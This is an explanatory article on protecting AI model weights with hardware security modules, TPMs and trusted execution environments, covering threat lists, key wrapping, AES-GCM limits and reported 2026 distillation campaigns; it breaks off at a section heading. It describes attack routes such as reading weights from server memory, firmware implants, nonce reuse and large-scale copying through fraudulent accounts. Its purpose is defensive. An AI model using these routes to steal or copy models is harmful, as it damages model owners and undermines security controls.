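# Protecting AI Models and Data with Hardware Security Modules and Trusted Platform Modules

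## What HSMs and TPMs are and what they hold

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores cryptographic keys and uses them on request. A trusted platform module (TPM) is a small security component in a computer that holds its own keys and records what software the computer started. Companies that run AI models can use an HSM to guard the key that unlocks an encrypted model, and a TPM to provide evidence about the server requesting that key. Both devices hold keys, hashes and a few small records, but not the model itself.

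Both devices predate AI companies' interest in them. HSMs originated in the 1970s, when banks needed to check customers' PINs at cash machines without letting their own staff see the keys behind the PINs. They are still typically used in payment systems, as well as in digital identity schemes and the certificate systems behind secure websites, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Hardware Security Module (HSM)*. TPMs came from a computer industry consortium, the Trusted Computing Group. *Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs)*, a University of Waterloo lecture (Caulfield, 2025), dates version 1.2 of the specification to 2005 and version 2.0 to 2014. Version 2.0 became an international standard in 2015, and Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library* lists a revision as recent as March 2026. More than two billion devices now contain a TPM, according to Trusted Computing Group's *How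 the TPM will protect computing devices over the next 25 years* (2025).

### Model weights and the two kinds of extraction

A trained neural network consists mostly of numbers called weights. Training starts with billions of random weights and gradually adjusts them until the network gives useful outputs. To run the model, a program reads the weights from a file and combines them with the user's input in a fixed series of calculations. Such programs are widely available, so anyone who has the weight file can run the model.

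A copy of that file works exactly as well as the original, and a thief who takes one avoids the computing bill, the data collection and the research. For this reason, *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, singles out weights as a particularly critical component to protect. The thief can also retrain the copy, for instance to remove its refusals. The owner still has the original, so nothing goes missing to reveal the theft, and no one can recall a copy once it is out.

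Our running example is an operator whose model has 70 billion parameters (also called weights), each stored as a 2-byte number, for a total of 140 GB. The operator splits the file into 28 pieces, or shards, of 5 GB each. To answer customers, 200 machines each load the whole model, so at any moment there are 200 working copies in memory (28,000 GB in total) besides the stored one. A single copy is not hard to move, since sending 140 GB over a network link of 10 gigabits per second takes just under two minutes at full speed.

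Security writers use "model extraction" for two attacks whose defences have little in common. The first, weight theft, means copying the weight files or reading the weights out of a machine's memory, which gives the thief the model itself. The second, copying by queries, means sending the model many inputs and training another model to imitate its answers. This produces only an approximation, and the attacker has to pay for the queries and the training, but needs only a customer's ordinary access.

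HSMs and TPMs help protect a model's weights against theft. They don't stop an attacker from copying the model by querying it, because that attacker never touches a weight file or a key, and the servers run approved software throughout. Operators can defend against this kind of copying by monitoring and limiting use. NSA advises them to watch for attempts to collect a model's responses in bulk and for high-frequency or repetitive inputs.

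### Keys, hashes, signatures and integrity

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a short random number, typically 32 bytes for a strong modern cipher. In the simplest kind of encryption, the same key scrambles and unscrambles the data. Other schemes pair a public key, which anyone may have, with a private key, which its owner keeps secret. After encrypting the 140 GB model, its owner still has to keep the 32-byte key secret, but the key is small enough to store inside a small protected device.

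A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The common function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 32 bytes, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different result. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same SHA-256 hash, although there is now a way to do it for SHA-1, the older function that TPM 1.2 used. But hashing involves no secret, so an intruder who can replace both a file and the list of expected hashes can make them match.

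A digital signature closes that gap. The owner of a private key signs a file's hash, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that someone able to use the private key approved exactly these bytes. In the example, the hashes of all 28 shards total 896 bytes, and one signature over that list covers the whole model.

Cryptography can provide data with confidentiality, which means stopping unauthorised viewing, and integrity, which means preventing or detecting unauthorised changes (Confidential Computing Consortium, 2022). A model has integrity if its weight files, and the configuration files that load with them, are byte-for-byte identical to the release its owner approved. A dataset has integrity if no records or labels have been added, removed or altered since its owner approved it.

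Both definitions rely on comparing a file with an earlier version of itself, so if an attacker added poisoned examples to a dataset before anyone hashed it, the dataset will pass every later check. Guarding against this requires knowing where data comes from, so NSA recommends a catalogue of trusted sources.

### Inside an HSM

NIST's *Hardware Security Module (HSM)*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, describes a device that both protects keys and does cryptography with them. An HSM takes in data, applies the key inside its own casing and returns the result. If it only stored keys and handed them out on request, each key would end up in the memory of the server that asked for it.

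In a data centre, an HSM is usually a module inside a flat box in a server rack or on a card that plugs into a server. Aumasson's *Hardening HSMs for Banking-Grade Crypto Wallets* describes what the module contains, based on seven years of running three models at Taurus, a company that safeguards crypto assets for banks. It has a processor, circuits that speed up cryptography, a stripped-down version of Linux, cryptographic libraries and a hardware source of random numbers. It accepts firmware updates only if they have a valid signature. An HSM is therefore a small computer, and its software can have bugs. Some models lack standard laptop protections against software exploits.

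Cloud providers also rent out HSMs. The customer may then share the hardware with others and reach it only through the provider's software. Aumasson asks how such a customer can be sure a real HSM is at the other end.

Programs talk to an HSM through a standard set of commands, most often the interface PKCS#11. They can ask it to:

- generate a key from its own random numbers;
- encrypt or decrypt data;
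- sign a hash, or compute a keyed checksum that shows whether a message has changed;
- encrypt one key with another, which cryptographers call wrapping, and decrypt it again.

Wrapping matters most for protecting a model because an HSM has limited storage and slow connections, so it handles a 32-byte key far more easily than 140 GB of weights. An administrator can divide one HSM into partitions with separate keys, users and roles.

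The central rule is that keys are used inside the device and do not leave it unencrypted. A key may still leave in wrapped (encrypted) form, which backups often depend on. This protection depends partly on the attributes set for each key. One attribute bars the device from revealing the key in plain form, and another bars it from exporting the key at all, even wrapped. Creating a key with lax attributes gives up the protection, so Aumasson recommends custom code in the HSM that checks the attributes and stops if they are too loose.

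An intruder can misuse a key without removing it from the HSM. Aumasson points out that an intruder who steals the credentials of a program that uses the HSM can send it requests freely, because the device does not filter them. The intruder cannot extract the key but can decrypt data with it for as long as the credentials work.

### Inside a TPM

A TPM is far smaller and cheaper, and its functions are fixed. It generates keys and random numbers, encrypts, signs, and keeps a record of the computer's start-up. NSA's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Use Cases* (2024) distinguishes three forms:

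- A discrete TPM is a separate chip on the computer's main board. It often has the stronger certification and tamper protection, but someone with physical access can eavesdrop on the wires that connect it to the processor.
- A firmware or integrated TPM does the same job inside the processor or another larger chip. That leaves far less wiring to probe, at the price of possibly weaker certification and more exposure to side channels, meaning leaks through timing, power use and the like.
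- A virtual TPM is software that offers the same commands to a virtual machine. Some draw on a physical TPM in the host, and others have no link to one.

The difference among virtual TPMs matters in practice. Since 2014, the US Department of Defense has required its branches to buy computers with TPMs, and NSA holds that a software TPM with no hardware security behind it does not meet the requirement. If the operator in the example rents its 200 machines from a cloud provider, their TPMs will probably be virtual and run by the provider.

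Every TPM has a unique built-in identity called the endorsement key, which works like a serial number that is hard to forge. Infineon's *OPTIGA™ TPM SLB9672 TPM 2.0 FW15.xx* (2024), the datasheet for one TPM, lists three endorsement keys, one for the RSA cryptosystem and two for elliptic-curve cryptography, with matching certificates. An endorsement key cannot sign messages, so the owner has to create a separate identity key in the TPM to get signed statements about a machine, normally when first setting the machine up.

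The same chip has 24 platform configuration registers (PCRs), which accumulate hashes of software as it starts and which no program can set freely. It also has 51 kB of permanent storage, enough for about 1,600 SHA-256 hashes. The example model is about 2.7 million times that size. The Trusted Computing Group's draft *PC Client Specific Platform TPM Profile for TPM 2.0* (2025) requires a PC's TPM to have only 11,026 bytes for general data and 6,896 for keys and similar objects. This is enough because a TPM needs to keep only one main secret permanently. As Caulfield explains, the TPM encrypts other keys under that secret and stores the results on the computer's disk. No other TPM can use them.

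A TPM on its own records what software a machine starts, compromised or not, but does not block it. NSA describes the TPM as "an observer by design" with no enforcement role, so some other party has to read the record and act on it. The Trusted Computing Group's 2025 overview instead says that a mismatch in the measurements keeps the machine from booting. NSA's account fits how the device works, since a TPM only responds to commands. A separate mechanism, Secure Boot, can block unapproved software at start-up.

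The Confidential Computing Consortium notes that a TPM can attest to data it holds, but not to data that a program passes to it for signing. If malware sends the TPM a false hash to sign, the TPM returns a valid signature over it.

### How a trusted execution environment differs

Neither device can run the example model. The model runs on the servers, where its weights have to be in memory in usable form. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates a program and its memory from the rest of the machine, including the operator's own software. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, describes how data stays encrypted in main memory until the processor needs it. The processor decrypts the data with a key specific to that workload, computes on it in isolation, and encrypts it again before writing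 it back. A TEE can protect a single process or, in newer designs from AMD, Intel and Arm, a whole virtual machine.

An HSM or a TPM protects keys and provides a predefined set of operations on them, while a TEE protects whatever program and data its user loads. The table compares the three and includes cost ratings from Red Hat's *Current Trusted Execution Environment landscape* (2019).

| | HSM | TPM | TEE |
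|---|---|---|---|
| Where it is | Separate box or card | Chip on the main board, or part of another chip | Inside the main processor |
| What it protects | Keys | Keys and the boot record | Any program and its data while running |
| Runs its user's own programs | On some models, as small add-ons | No | Yes |
| Cost | High | Very low | None (built in) |

The Confidential Computing Consortium maintains that key-management software inside a TEE reaches security comparable to a traditional HSM, but ANSSI's analysis makes that hard to accept in general. Processor makers explicitly exclude physical attacks from the threats their TEEs are meant to withstand, while tamper resistance is a major reason to buy an HSM. ANSSI also judges TEEs too weak against a hostile administrator who mounts a targeted, active attack, though it still recommends them as an extra layer of protection.

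### The April 2024 guidance

The clearest official advice on using such hardware for AI models is the guidance that NSA published on 15 April 2024 with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It covers organisations that deploy other developers' AI systems on their own premises or in a private cloud. NSA (2024) named defence contractors and the owners of national security systems as the intended readers, but developers can also apply the advice on model weights because it doesn't depend on who trained the model.

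The agencies recommend encrypting stored weights, outputs and logs, and keeping the encryption keys in an HSM that decrypts on demand. For every release of a model, they advise operators to archive an encrypted copy in tamper-proof storage and to put the hashes, the keys or both in a secure vault or HSM. The stated reason is to prevent an intruder from getting both the encrypted model and its key from a single location. They also tell operators to isolate weight storage "aggressively" in a protected vault, a highly restricted network zone or an HSM. For a 140 GB model, the HSM option can only sensibly mean storing the keys there rather than the weights.

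NSA and its partners also recommend measures that need no special device. Only a few privileged users should have access to model weights, under two-person control so that no one can act alone. Interfaces should return only the data a task needs. Operators should switch off hardware communication features they do not use.

The guidance does not mention TPMs, and its encryption advice concerns stored weights. In the example, that advice covers the 28 shards but not the 200 machines that hold the decrypted model in memory. An operator could fully follow the HSM advice with a device that unlocks the model for any server that supplies the right password, regardless of what software the server is running.

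## Deciding which thefts and changes the hardware must stop

An HSM that unlocks the model for any server with the right password protects well against a thief who steals a backup, but hardly at all against one who takes over a server. Whether that is good enough depends on the attacks the operator expects. Before buying anything, the operator should list the ways someone could steal or alter the model and mark which of them each device would stop.

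### Listing the routes

An operator can build the list by following the weights from the training machines to the servers that answer customers and noting every place where a copy is stored, including backups and researchers' computers. For each copy, the operator records whether it is encrypted, where the key is and who can use that key. Following the same path also shows where someone could change a file or a program. For each of these places, the operator records what would detect a change before the model answers its next customer.

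*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists possible attacks on the most advanced models, drawing on interviews with 32 experts. RAND kept an attack on the list if it found a real case, if most of the experts who commented thought the attack likely, or if several of them vouched for cases outside the public record. The experts then estimated how feasible each attack was for attackers of different strengths. A company with one model can write a rougher version of this assessment on a single page.

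RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two. The models were Meta's LLaMA and one from the French company Mistral, and neither leak seems to have involved a break-in. Meta had sent LLaMA to approved researchers, and Mistral blamed an employee of a customer with early access. The threat list should therefore include everyone who legitimately receives the weights, since an HSM cannot protect the weights once a recipient has a decrypted copy.

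The table below covers the main routes for the running example, assuming that the operator has encrypted the 28 shards and keeps the key in an HSM, and that each server has a TPM.

| Route | Does an HSM stop it? | Does a TPM stop it? | What else the operator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft: stolen disk or backup | Yes, if no copy of the key sits with the files | Partly, by tying a disk's key to one machine | Encryption of every copy, including old backups |
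| Theft: insider with storage access | Yes, unless the insider can also use the key | No | Different staff for storage and keys |
| Theft: intruder with administrator rights on a serving machine | No | Only if the intruder's changes show up in the boot record | Memory isolation, limits on outgoing traffic |
| Theft: physical access to a server | Only for encrypted files on its disk | Only for encrypted files on its disk | Locked rooms, tamper protection |
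| Theft: copying by queries | No | No | Monitoring and limits on use |
| Change: altered files in storage | Detects it, if the HSM signs the files' hashes and servers check the signature | No | Servers that refuse files failing the check |
| Change: altered boot software | No | Detects it, if another machine checks the record | A rule that such a server gets no key |
| Change: altered memory | No | No | Memory isolation, repeated checks |
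| Change: data poisoned before anyone signed it | No | No | Knowledge of where the data came from |

Several of these entries are true only under a condition, which the operator should test. For the first two rows, a tester can log in as a storage administrator, copy a shard and a recent backup to another computer, and try to load them. If either loads, the "yes" is wrong. For altered boot software, the tester can start a server with a harmless but unapproved change and check whether the server still gets the key.

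A thief who steals a whole server also gets its TPM. If the operator has set the server to unlock its disk at start-up without a password, it will do so wherever the thief turns it on.

An attacker can reach boot software remotely. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) describes the baseboard management controller, a small separate processor that administrators use to manage a server remotely. It can install firmware updates and control how the machine starts. An attacker who takes it over can plant code that survives reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the disk. This is the row where a TPM helps most, because ordinary security software runs too late to detect such code.

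### Why a key in hardware does not protect a running model

A server has to decrypt the model to run it, because the chips that run it, called AI accelerators, multiply the unencrypted weights by numbers derived from the user's input. When one of the 200 machines starts, it sends the HSM the encrypted key for the shards, and the HSM returns the decrypted key. The server then decrypts all 140 GB and loads the weights into the accelerators' memory.

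From then on, the operator could unplug the HSM and the model on that machine would keep answering customers. An intruder with administrator rights can copy the weights out of memory, or find the shards' key there and use it to decrypt a stolen copy of the files. Neither attack requires a request to the HSM, so its log would contain only the ordinary request from when the server started.

A TPM helps little here because it records what the machine loaded at start-up, and an intruder who gets in later through a bug in approved software can leave that record unchanged. Weights may also remain in an accelerator's memory after the work ends. Guo and Tomlinson warn that if nobody clears that memory, the next customer to use the chip may be able to read them.

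If the key stays in hardware, a thief can't read a stolen disk, backup or intercepted file without reaching a running server or someone who can use the key. The example has 200 such servers, though, so removing administrator rights from people who don't need them may help more than a better HSM. A TEE can shut out many of the remaining administrators, but it doesn't reliably stop an attacker with physical access.

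### Copying by queries in 2026

Every signature and boot record stays correct while an attacker copies a model by queries, so neither device has anything to detect.

Querying a model has occasionally revealed some of its actual weights. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20 in query fees by applying algebra to the numerical scores that the public interface returned. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to hinder the attack. But one layer is a small part of a model, and the copying that AI companies reported in 2026 was large-scale imitation.

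Training one model on another's answers is called distillation. Companies routinely do it with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing it covertly with its Claude models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, it said they had generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with MiniMax responsible for over 13 million. It also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Google and OpenAI also reported copying by Chinese companies that month, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*.

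Anthropic's later counts were much higher. It first attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to Alibaba-affiliated operators using more than 25,000 accounts. In September it reported 151 million exchanges by Alibaba-affiliated operators between May and July, the most of the seven campaigns covered in The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.

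Individual accounts may not look unusual. The February campaigns averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per account in total. Even at the Alibaba-linked peak, accounts averaged around 850 exchanges a day, or one every 100 seconds, which a customer's coding agent could plausibly produce. A simple limit per customer would miss much of this traffic. Anthropic relied on patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and thousands of near-identical prompts.

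Some companies that copy a model never contact its operator. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes resellers that give people access to Claude, save their conversations and sell the transcripts to AI labs. SenseTime, a Chinese company, bought such transcripts to train its models.

These figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the subject, but the US government has made similar accusations. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba, and lists models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as targets alongside Claude. However, the number of exchanges measures the attackers' effort and is only a loose guide to how much of a model's ability they copied.

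The three agencies recommend that AI companies watch for suspicious patterns, such as new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits. They also suggest sharing intelligence with other companies and subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers. None of this involves the hardware that protects keys. Guo and Tomlinson assign the job to the gateway that receives customers' requests, and call logging each query with its answer an important first step.

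Such defences can work. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its internal reasoning before answering, which makes transcripts less useful for training, and it requires proof of identity from accounts that show signs of resale. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimated from early evidence that these measures had reduced harvested data by around 90 to 99 percent. A 90 percent cut to a campaign of 151 million exchanges would still leave about 15 million, nearly as many as in the three February campaigns together.

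### Matching attackers to security levels

Some attack routes need only a careless employee, while others need a large organisation working for years. RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and defined a security level (SL) for each. A company at a given level can probably stop attackers in the corresponding class and any weaker class.

| Level | Attackers | Rough size of one operation |
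|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies and similar institutions | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of these institutions | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

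An amateur can exploit a lost disk or an unprotected backup, but encryption protects both if the key is kept secure. Insiders are first included as a threat at SL3. Against them, the HSM's tamper-resistant casing matters less than the rules about who may use its keys. Tampering with servers in a guarded building, or with chips before delivery, mostly requires the resources of attackers considered at SL4 or SL5. Copying a model by querying it doesn't fit the scale well, because the organisations doing it have large budgets but use access that almost any customer can buy.

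RAND's analysis covers the theft and copying of weights but not attacks on a model's integrity, so the operator has to judge for itself who might alter the model. The analysis also assumes that leading models take up terabytes, a size that makes theft easier to notice or prevent. The 140 GB model in the example gets much less protection from its size.

### What the 2026 drafts ask of the hardware

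*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI labs, government specialists and data centre operators. The March draft covers only the requirements that take years to prepare, so that labs could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

Its main proposal for protecting weights in memory is to move the keys into the accelerators. Each accelerator would have a secure element, a small protected component for keys, which the rest of the server cannot access. Data would arrive encrypted, and only the accelerator would decrypt it, so a server administrator would never see usable weights. Each accelerator would also have an identity key from the factory and, before receiving sensitive data, would use signed evidence to prove which firmware it had started.

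Thiergart and colleagues want tamper protection to cover the computing cores and memory, where the weights are unencrypted during use, as well as the component that holds the keys. An HSM already protects its keys from tampering, but extending that protection to an entire accelerator is much harder. Thiergart and colleagues also recommend requiring two people for operations on the weights or the keys that protect them, and enforcing this with cryptography, for instance by splitting a secret between the two people.

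One safeguard in the draft does not depend on keys. Machines that hold weights would sit in isolated zones, and hardware would limit the data leaving each zone so tightly that copying out the model would take impractically long. This works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave. If each of the 200 machines in the example sent customers 4,000 bytes of text per second, together they would send 140 GB in about two days, so a limit that allowed this output would not delay theft of the weights for long.

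The draft leaves several questions open:

- Will accelerators that meet the requirements be available in time? Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on a TEE in the server's main processor for memory isolation.
- Can an accelerator stop a compromised server from leaking weights through a series of operations, each of which is allowed on its own?
- Is the commercial certification that the draft requires for network encryption devices strong enough, or do these need NSA's stricter approval?
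- Can a private company vet its staff well enough without government help?

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists a more radical research goal, a secure weight module that would store the weights and do all the computing inside one tamper-resistant device.

Guo and Tomlinson's analysis is much less specific. NIST published it in July 2026 as a draft of Special Publication 800-239 and took comments until 25 September. It recommends a hardware root of trust, meaning a component on which a machine's other security checks rely, and gives the TPM as an example. The draft describes such components as verifying software before it runs, but a TPM only records what runs. It recommends TEEs to protect data in use.

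The NIST draft does not specify where an operator should keep a model's keys or how strong an attacker the hardware should withstand. It leaves buildings, staff and the supply chain to a separate project, and acknowledges that AI data centres still have no established security standards of their own. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* advises starting from a proven general baseline and adding to it. A standard for SL3 may follow, since the agenda for a July 2026 workshop (NIST, 2026) lists a RAND talk on one.

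### Two companies with the same model

Suppose two companies each run the example model on 200 machines. The first worries mainly about its own staff, so it aims for SL3. It encrypts the shards, keeps the key in an HSM that does not export it, and gives the storage team no access to the HSM. Changing the HSM's settings takes two people. A storage administrator acting alone can then copy all 28 shards but cannot decrypt them.

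This company's main remaining risk is the engineers who can log in to the serving machines. It should cut their number and have another machine check each server's TPM record before the server gets the key, so that no engineer can obtain the key with altered boot software. It should also add a fast-acting alarm on outgoing traffic, because someone using even a tenth of a 10-gigabit link could copy out the whole model in under 20 minutes. If the company rents its machines, the cloud provider's administrators are insiders too, and the provider probably runs the TPMs, which strengthens the case for a TEE. The company doesn't need radio-shielded rooms, but it does need a separate budget for detecting attempts to copy the model through queries.

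The second company fears a state. It needs all the first company's protections and more, because a state could also recruit one of the company's engineers, tamper with a server before delivery or break in through a software bug that nobody else knows about. The company cannot simply adopt the SL5 draft, which prohibits any connection to outside networks, because it has customers to serve. The draft is chiefly for labs whose models do AI research internally.

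The company therefore has to choose between keeping the model off public servers and accepting a level below SL5. If it keeps serving customers, it can run the model on fewer machines, in a building it controls, with TEEs that cover the accelerators. An HSM and TPM checks still help, because they make the state's operation harder and more expensive. But the company should not put a model on those servers if it could not accept a state obtaining a copy.

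## Encrypting the weights and keeping the key in an HSM

Both companies start by encrypting the 28 weight shards with data keys. They then encrypt the data keys with a wrapping key, which is the only key that has to stay inside the HSM.

### The procedure

The operator prepares each release once, on a machine that already holds the plain weights:

1. An administrator has the HSM generate a wrapping key from its own random numbers, with attributes that forbid export.
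2. The machine obtains 28 random data keys, one per shard, which the HSM can supply.
3. The machine encrypts each 5 GB shard with its data key. It uses authenticated encryption, which scrambles the data and also computes a short tag with the key. If anyone later alters the encrypted file, the tag no longer matches and decryption fails.
4. The machine sends the data keys to the HSM, which encrypts them under the wrapping key and returns the results. AES Key Wrap, a common method, turns each 32-byte key into 40 bytes, so the 28 wrapped keys come to 1,120 bytes.
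5. The operator stores each encrypted shard with its tag and wrapped key, then erases the plain data keys and plain shards from the machine.

When a serving machine starts, it downloads the encrypted shards, logs in to the HSM and sends it the 28 wrapped keys. The HSM decrypts (unwraps) them and returns the data keys. The machine decrypts the shards, checks their tags, loads the weights into its accelerators and erases the data keys from its memory. Separately, the machine's TPM helps to check whether the machine runs approved software.

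A wrapped key can safely sit next to the file it unlocks, because it is useless to anyone who can't use the HSM. Cloud key services can generate and wrap a data key in one command. The AWS documentation page *GenerateDataKey* describes a command that returns a new data key in both plain and encrypted form, so the customer can store the encrypted copy with the data.

The erasing in step 5 is easy to neglect. The NSA advises irretrievably deleting models and keys at the end of any process that exposes them. Deleting a file normally leaves its contents on the disk for a while, so the machine used for preparation should have an encrypted disk or work entirely in memory.

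Data keys are an exception to the rule that keys do not leave an HSM unencrypted, because an ordinary server needs them to decrypt the weights. In PKCS#11, the unwrap command leaves the decrypted key inside the HSM, so the server can instead ask the HSM to decrypt the wrapped key as if it were ordinary data. The operator should then allow the wrapping key to encrypt and decrypt data but not to wrap other keys in the HSM. Otherwise, an intruder who could use the wrapping key might wrap another key with it and decrypt the result to get that key in plain form.

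The tag can also cover information that stays unencrypted, such as the model's name, release number and shard number. Without this, someone who can write to storage could swap two shards along with their wrapped keys, or restore shards from an old release, and each file would still decrypt without error. If the server supplies the release and shard numbers it expects when decrypting, a swapped or outdated shard fails the check.

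### Why the weights stay outside the HSM

HSMs have very little memory. Thales' 2026 product brief *Luna Network HSM 7* lists models with 4 MB to 64 MB. Storing 140 GB of weights would take more than 2,000 of the 64 MB HSMs.

HSMs are also slow at bulk decryption. At 100 MB per second, an HSM would take about 23 minutes to decrypt the whole model for one server and about 78 hours to do it for all 200 servers in turn. That speed is realistic. Microsoft lists 10,000 decryptions per second of 4 KB each for its Azure Cloud HSM, which is about 41 MB per second, or up to three times as much when all three of the service's partitions are available. At those speeds, starting the 200 servers would take between two and a half and eight days. An ordinary server processor has built-in instructions for this cipher and can decrypt more than a gigabyte per second on a single core, so it needs a couple of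 minutes at most to decrypt its own copy of the model.

Wrapped keys put much less load on the HSM. Unwrapping 28 keys for each of the 200 servers takes 5,600 operations, or 5.6 seconds at 1,000 per second. Most published rates are higher. Thales gives 2,000 to 17,000 operations per second with the cipher mode AES-GCM, depending on the HSM model. Microsoft measured 2,200 unwraps per second on Azure Managed HSM, a different service from Cloud HSM. AWS's *Request quotas* lists a limit of 10,000 operations per second for a customer using its key management service in the London region. Thales' *AWS XKS Performance Summary* reports the lowest rates, roughly 500 to 840 operations per second, for a key manager passing requests to one HSM.

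| Device or service | Operations per second | Time for 5,600 unwraps |
|---|---|---|
| Luna Network HSM 7, slowest and fastest models (Thales) | 2,000 to 17,000 | 2.8 to 0.3 seconds |
| Azure Cloud HSM (Microsoft) | 10,000 | 0.6 seconds |
| Azure Managed HSM (Microsoft) | 2,200 | 2.5 seconds |
| Key management service, London quota (AWS) | 10,000 | 0.6 seconds |
| Key manager in front of one HSM (Thales) | 500 to 840 | 11 to 7 seconds |

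The rates are only roughly comparable, since some count unwraps and others count general encryption operations. But even the lowest rate is sufficient, because downloading 140 GB takes each server far longer than the HSM operation. Microsoft recommends keeping only the wrapping key in the HSM when a customer has a lot of data to encrypt.

Client connections and logins can be a tighter limit than cryptography. A cluster in AWS CloudHSM, Amazon's rented HSM service, accepts 900 client connections at once, according to AWS, which is enough for 200 servers running one connected program each but not five. Customers also reported slow logins on a newer type of CloudHSM when many clients connected at once, which AWS fixed in December 2025, according to HashiCorp's *Increased Authentication Latency with AWS CloudHSM hsm2m.medium Instance Type*. Restarting all of an operator's servers after a power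 cut would cause many clients to connect at once.

### How AES-GCM limits message size and nonces

AES-GCM is the most widely used form of authenticated encryption. The NIST standard that defines it, *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2007), sets two limits that matter for large models.

AES-GCM generates a stream of random-looking bits from the key, a block counter and a nonce, which is a number (normally 12 bytes long) for use only once with a given key. It combines the stream with the data by exclusive-or (XOR, written ⊕), which flips each data bit where the stream has a 1. Applying the same stream again flips the bits back.

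The counter is 32 bits long, and each value yields 16 bytes of stream. The standard leaves 2³² − 2 values for the data, so one message can be at most

(2³² − 2) × 16 = 68,719,476,704 bytes,

which is 32 bytes short of 64 GiB, or about 68.7 GB. The example model is twice that size, so the operator cannot encrypt it as a single message. A 5 GB shard uses only 7 percent of the allowance. If a program ignored the limit, the counter would start again and the stream would repeat within the same file.

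A repeated stream is disastrous, which is also why nonces must not repeat. Suppose a program encrypts two shards, W₁ and W₂, with the same key and nonce. Both get the same stream S, so the encrypted files are C₁ = W₁ ⊕ S and C₂ = W₂ ⊕ S. A thief who has both files can compute

C₁ ⊕ C₂ = W₁ ⊕ W₂.

The stream cancels out, so the thief doesn't need the key. A thief who knows W₁ can immediately compute the second shard. The thief could easily know W₁ if the owner built the model from a public one, since some shards may be identical to files that anyone can download.

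Dworkin warns that if a nonce is repeated, an attacker can probably also work out the secret value behind the tags and then forge them. An attacker who knows the original weights could then replace them with weights of their choice, and the server would accept the altered file. He considers unique nonces almost as important as keeping the key secret.

The simplest safeguard is to generate a new data key every time the machine encrypts a shard. Repeating a nonce is then harmless, because the key is different each time. The danger arises when a program crashes halfway, restarts with the same key and nonce, and encrypts a file that has changed in the meantime. The restarted program should discard the old key and start again with a new one.

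Many programs cut files into small pieces so that a server can check each piece as it arrives instead of waiting for all 5 GB. Each piece needs its own nonce. AWS's encryption library uses 4 KB pieces by default and numbers them with a counter, which serves as the nonce. A 5 GB shard has about 1.2 million pieces, far below the 4.3 billion that the counter allows.

Random nonces can repeat by chance, so Dworkin allows at most 2³² encryptions (about 4.3 billion) per key when they are used. An operator that used one data key for everything, with a random nonce for each 4 KB piece, would make 34 million encryptions per release and reach the limit after about 125 releases. Larger services reach it sooner. In its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025), NIST asked whether to endorse methods that derive a fresh key for each message. Another mode, AES-GCM-SIV, tolerates a limited number of repeated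 nonces, according to a draft from the IRTF, an internet research body.

### Owning an HSM, renting one or using a key service

An operator that buys its own HSMs decides who can physically access them, who can log in and which settings apply. On some HSMs it can also run its own code, such as the check on key attributes that Aumasson recommends. But it needs trained staff, secure rooms and at least two devices, because if the only HSM fails, no server can load the model.

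With a rented cloud HSM, the provider looks after the hardware and the customer manages the keys and users. For production use, AWS recommends at least two HSMs in separate data centres, and at least three if newly generated keys must survive a failure. Aumasson points out that cloud customers can't run their own code in the HSM and have limited control over its PKCS#11 settings.

With a key management service, the customer doesn't use the HSM directly but sends requests to the provider's software, which checks permissions and passes them on. AWS's *Encrypt* describes how its service sends an encrypted copy of the customer's key, along with the data, to any available HSM in the region. That HSM decrypts the key, derives a new one from it and uses the new key to encrypt up to 4 KB of data. The service is easy to connect to 200 servers, and the provider handles backups and spare capacity. But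 the provider's software controls who may use the key, so the customer has to trust both that software and the people who run it.

The best choice depends largely on where the model runs. If a company rents its serving machines and uses no TEE, the provider's administrators can already access the weights in memory. Buying an HSM would add little protection against them, so a key management service is reasonable. A company that fears attack by a state and runs the model in its own building should own its HSMs, since renting one would mean trusting an outside organisation with the key. In either case, the company should check a device's certificates and known failures before relying on it.

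### How many keys, and what each may do

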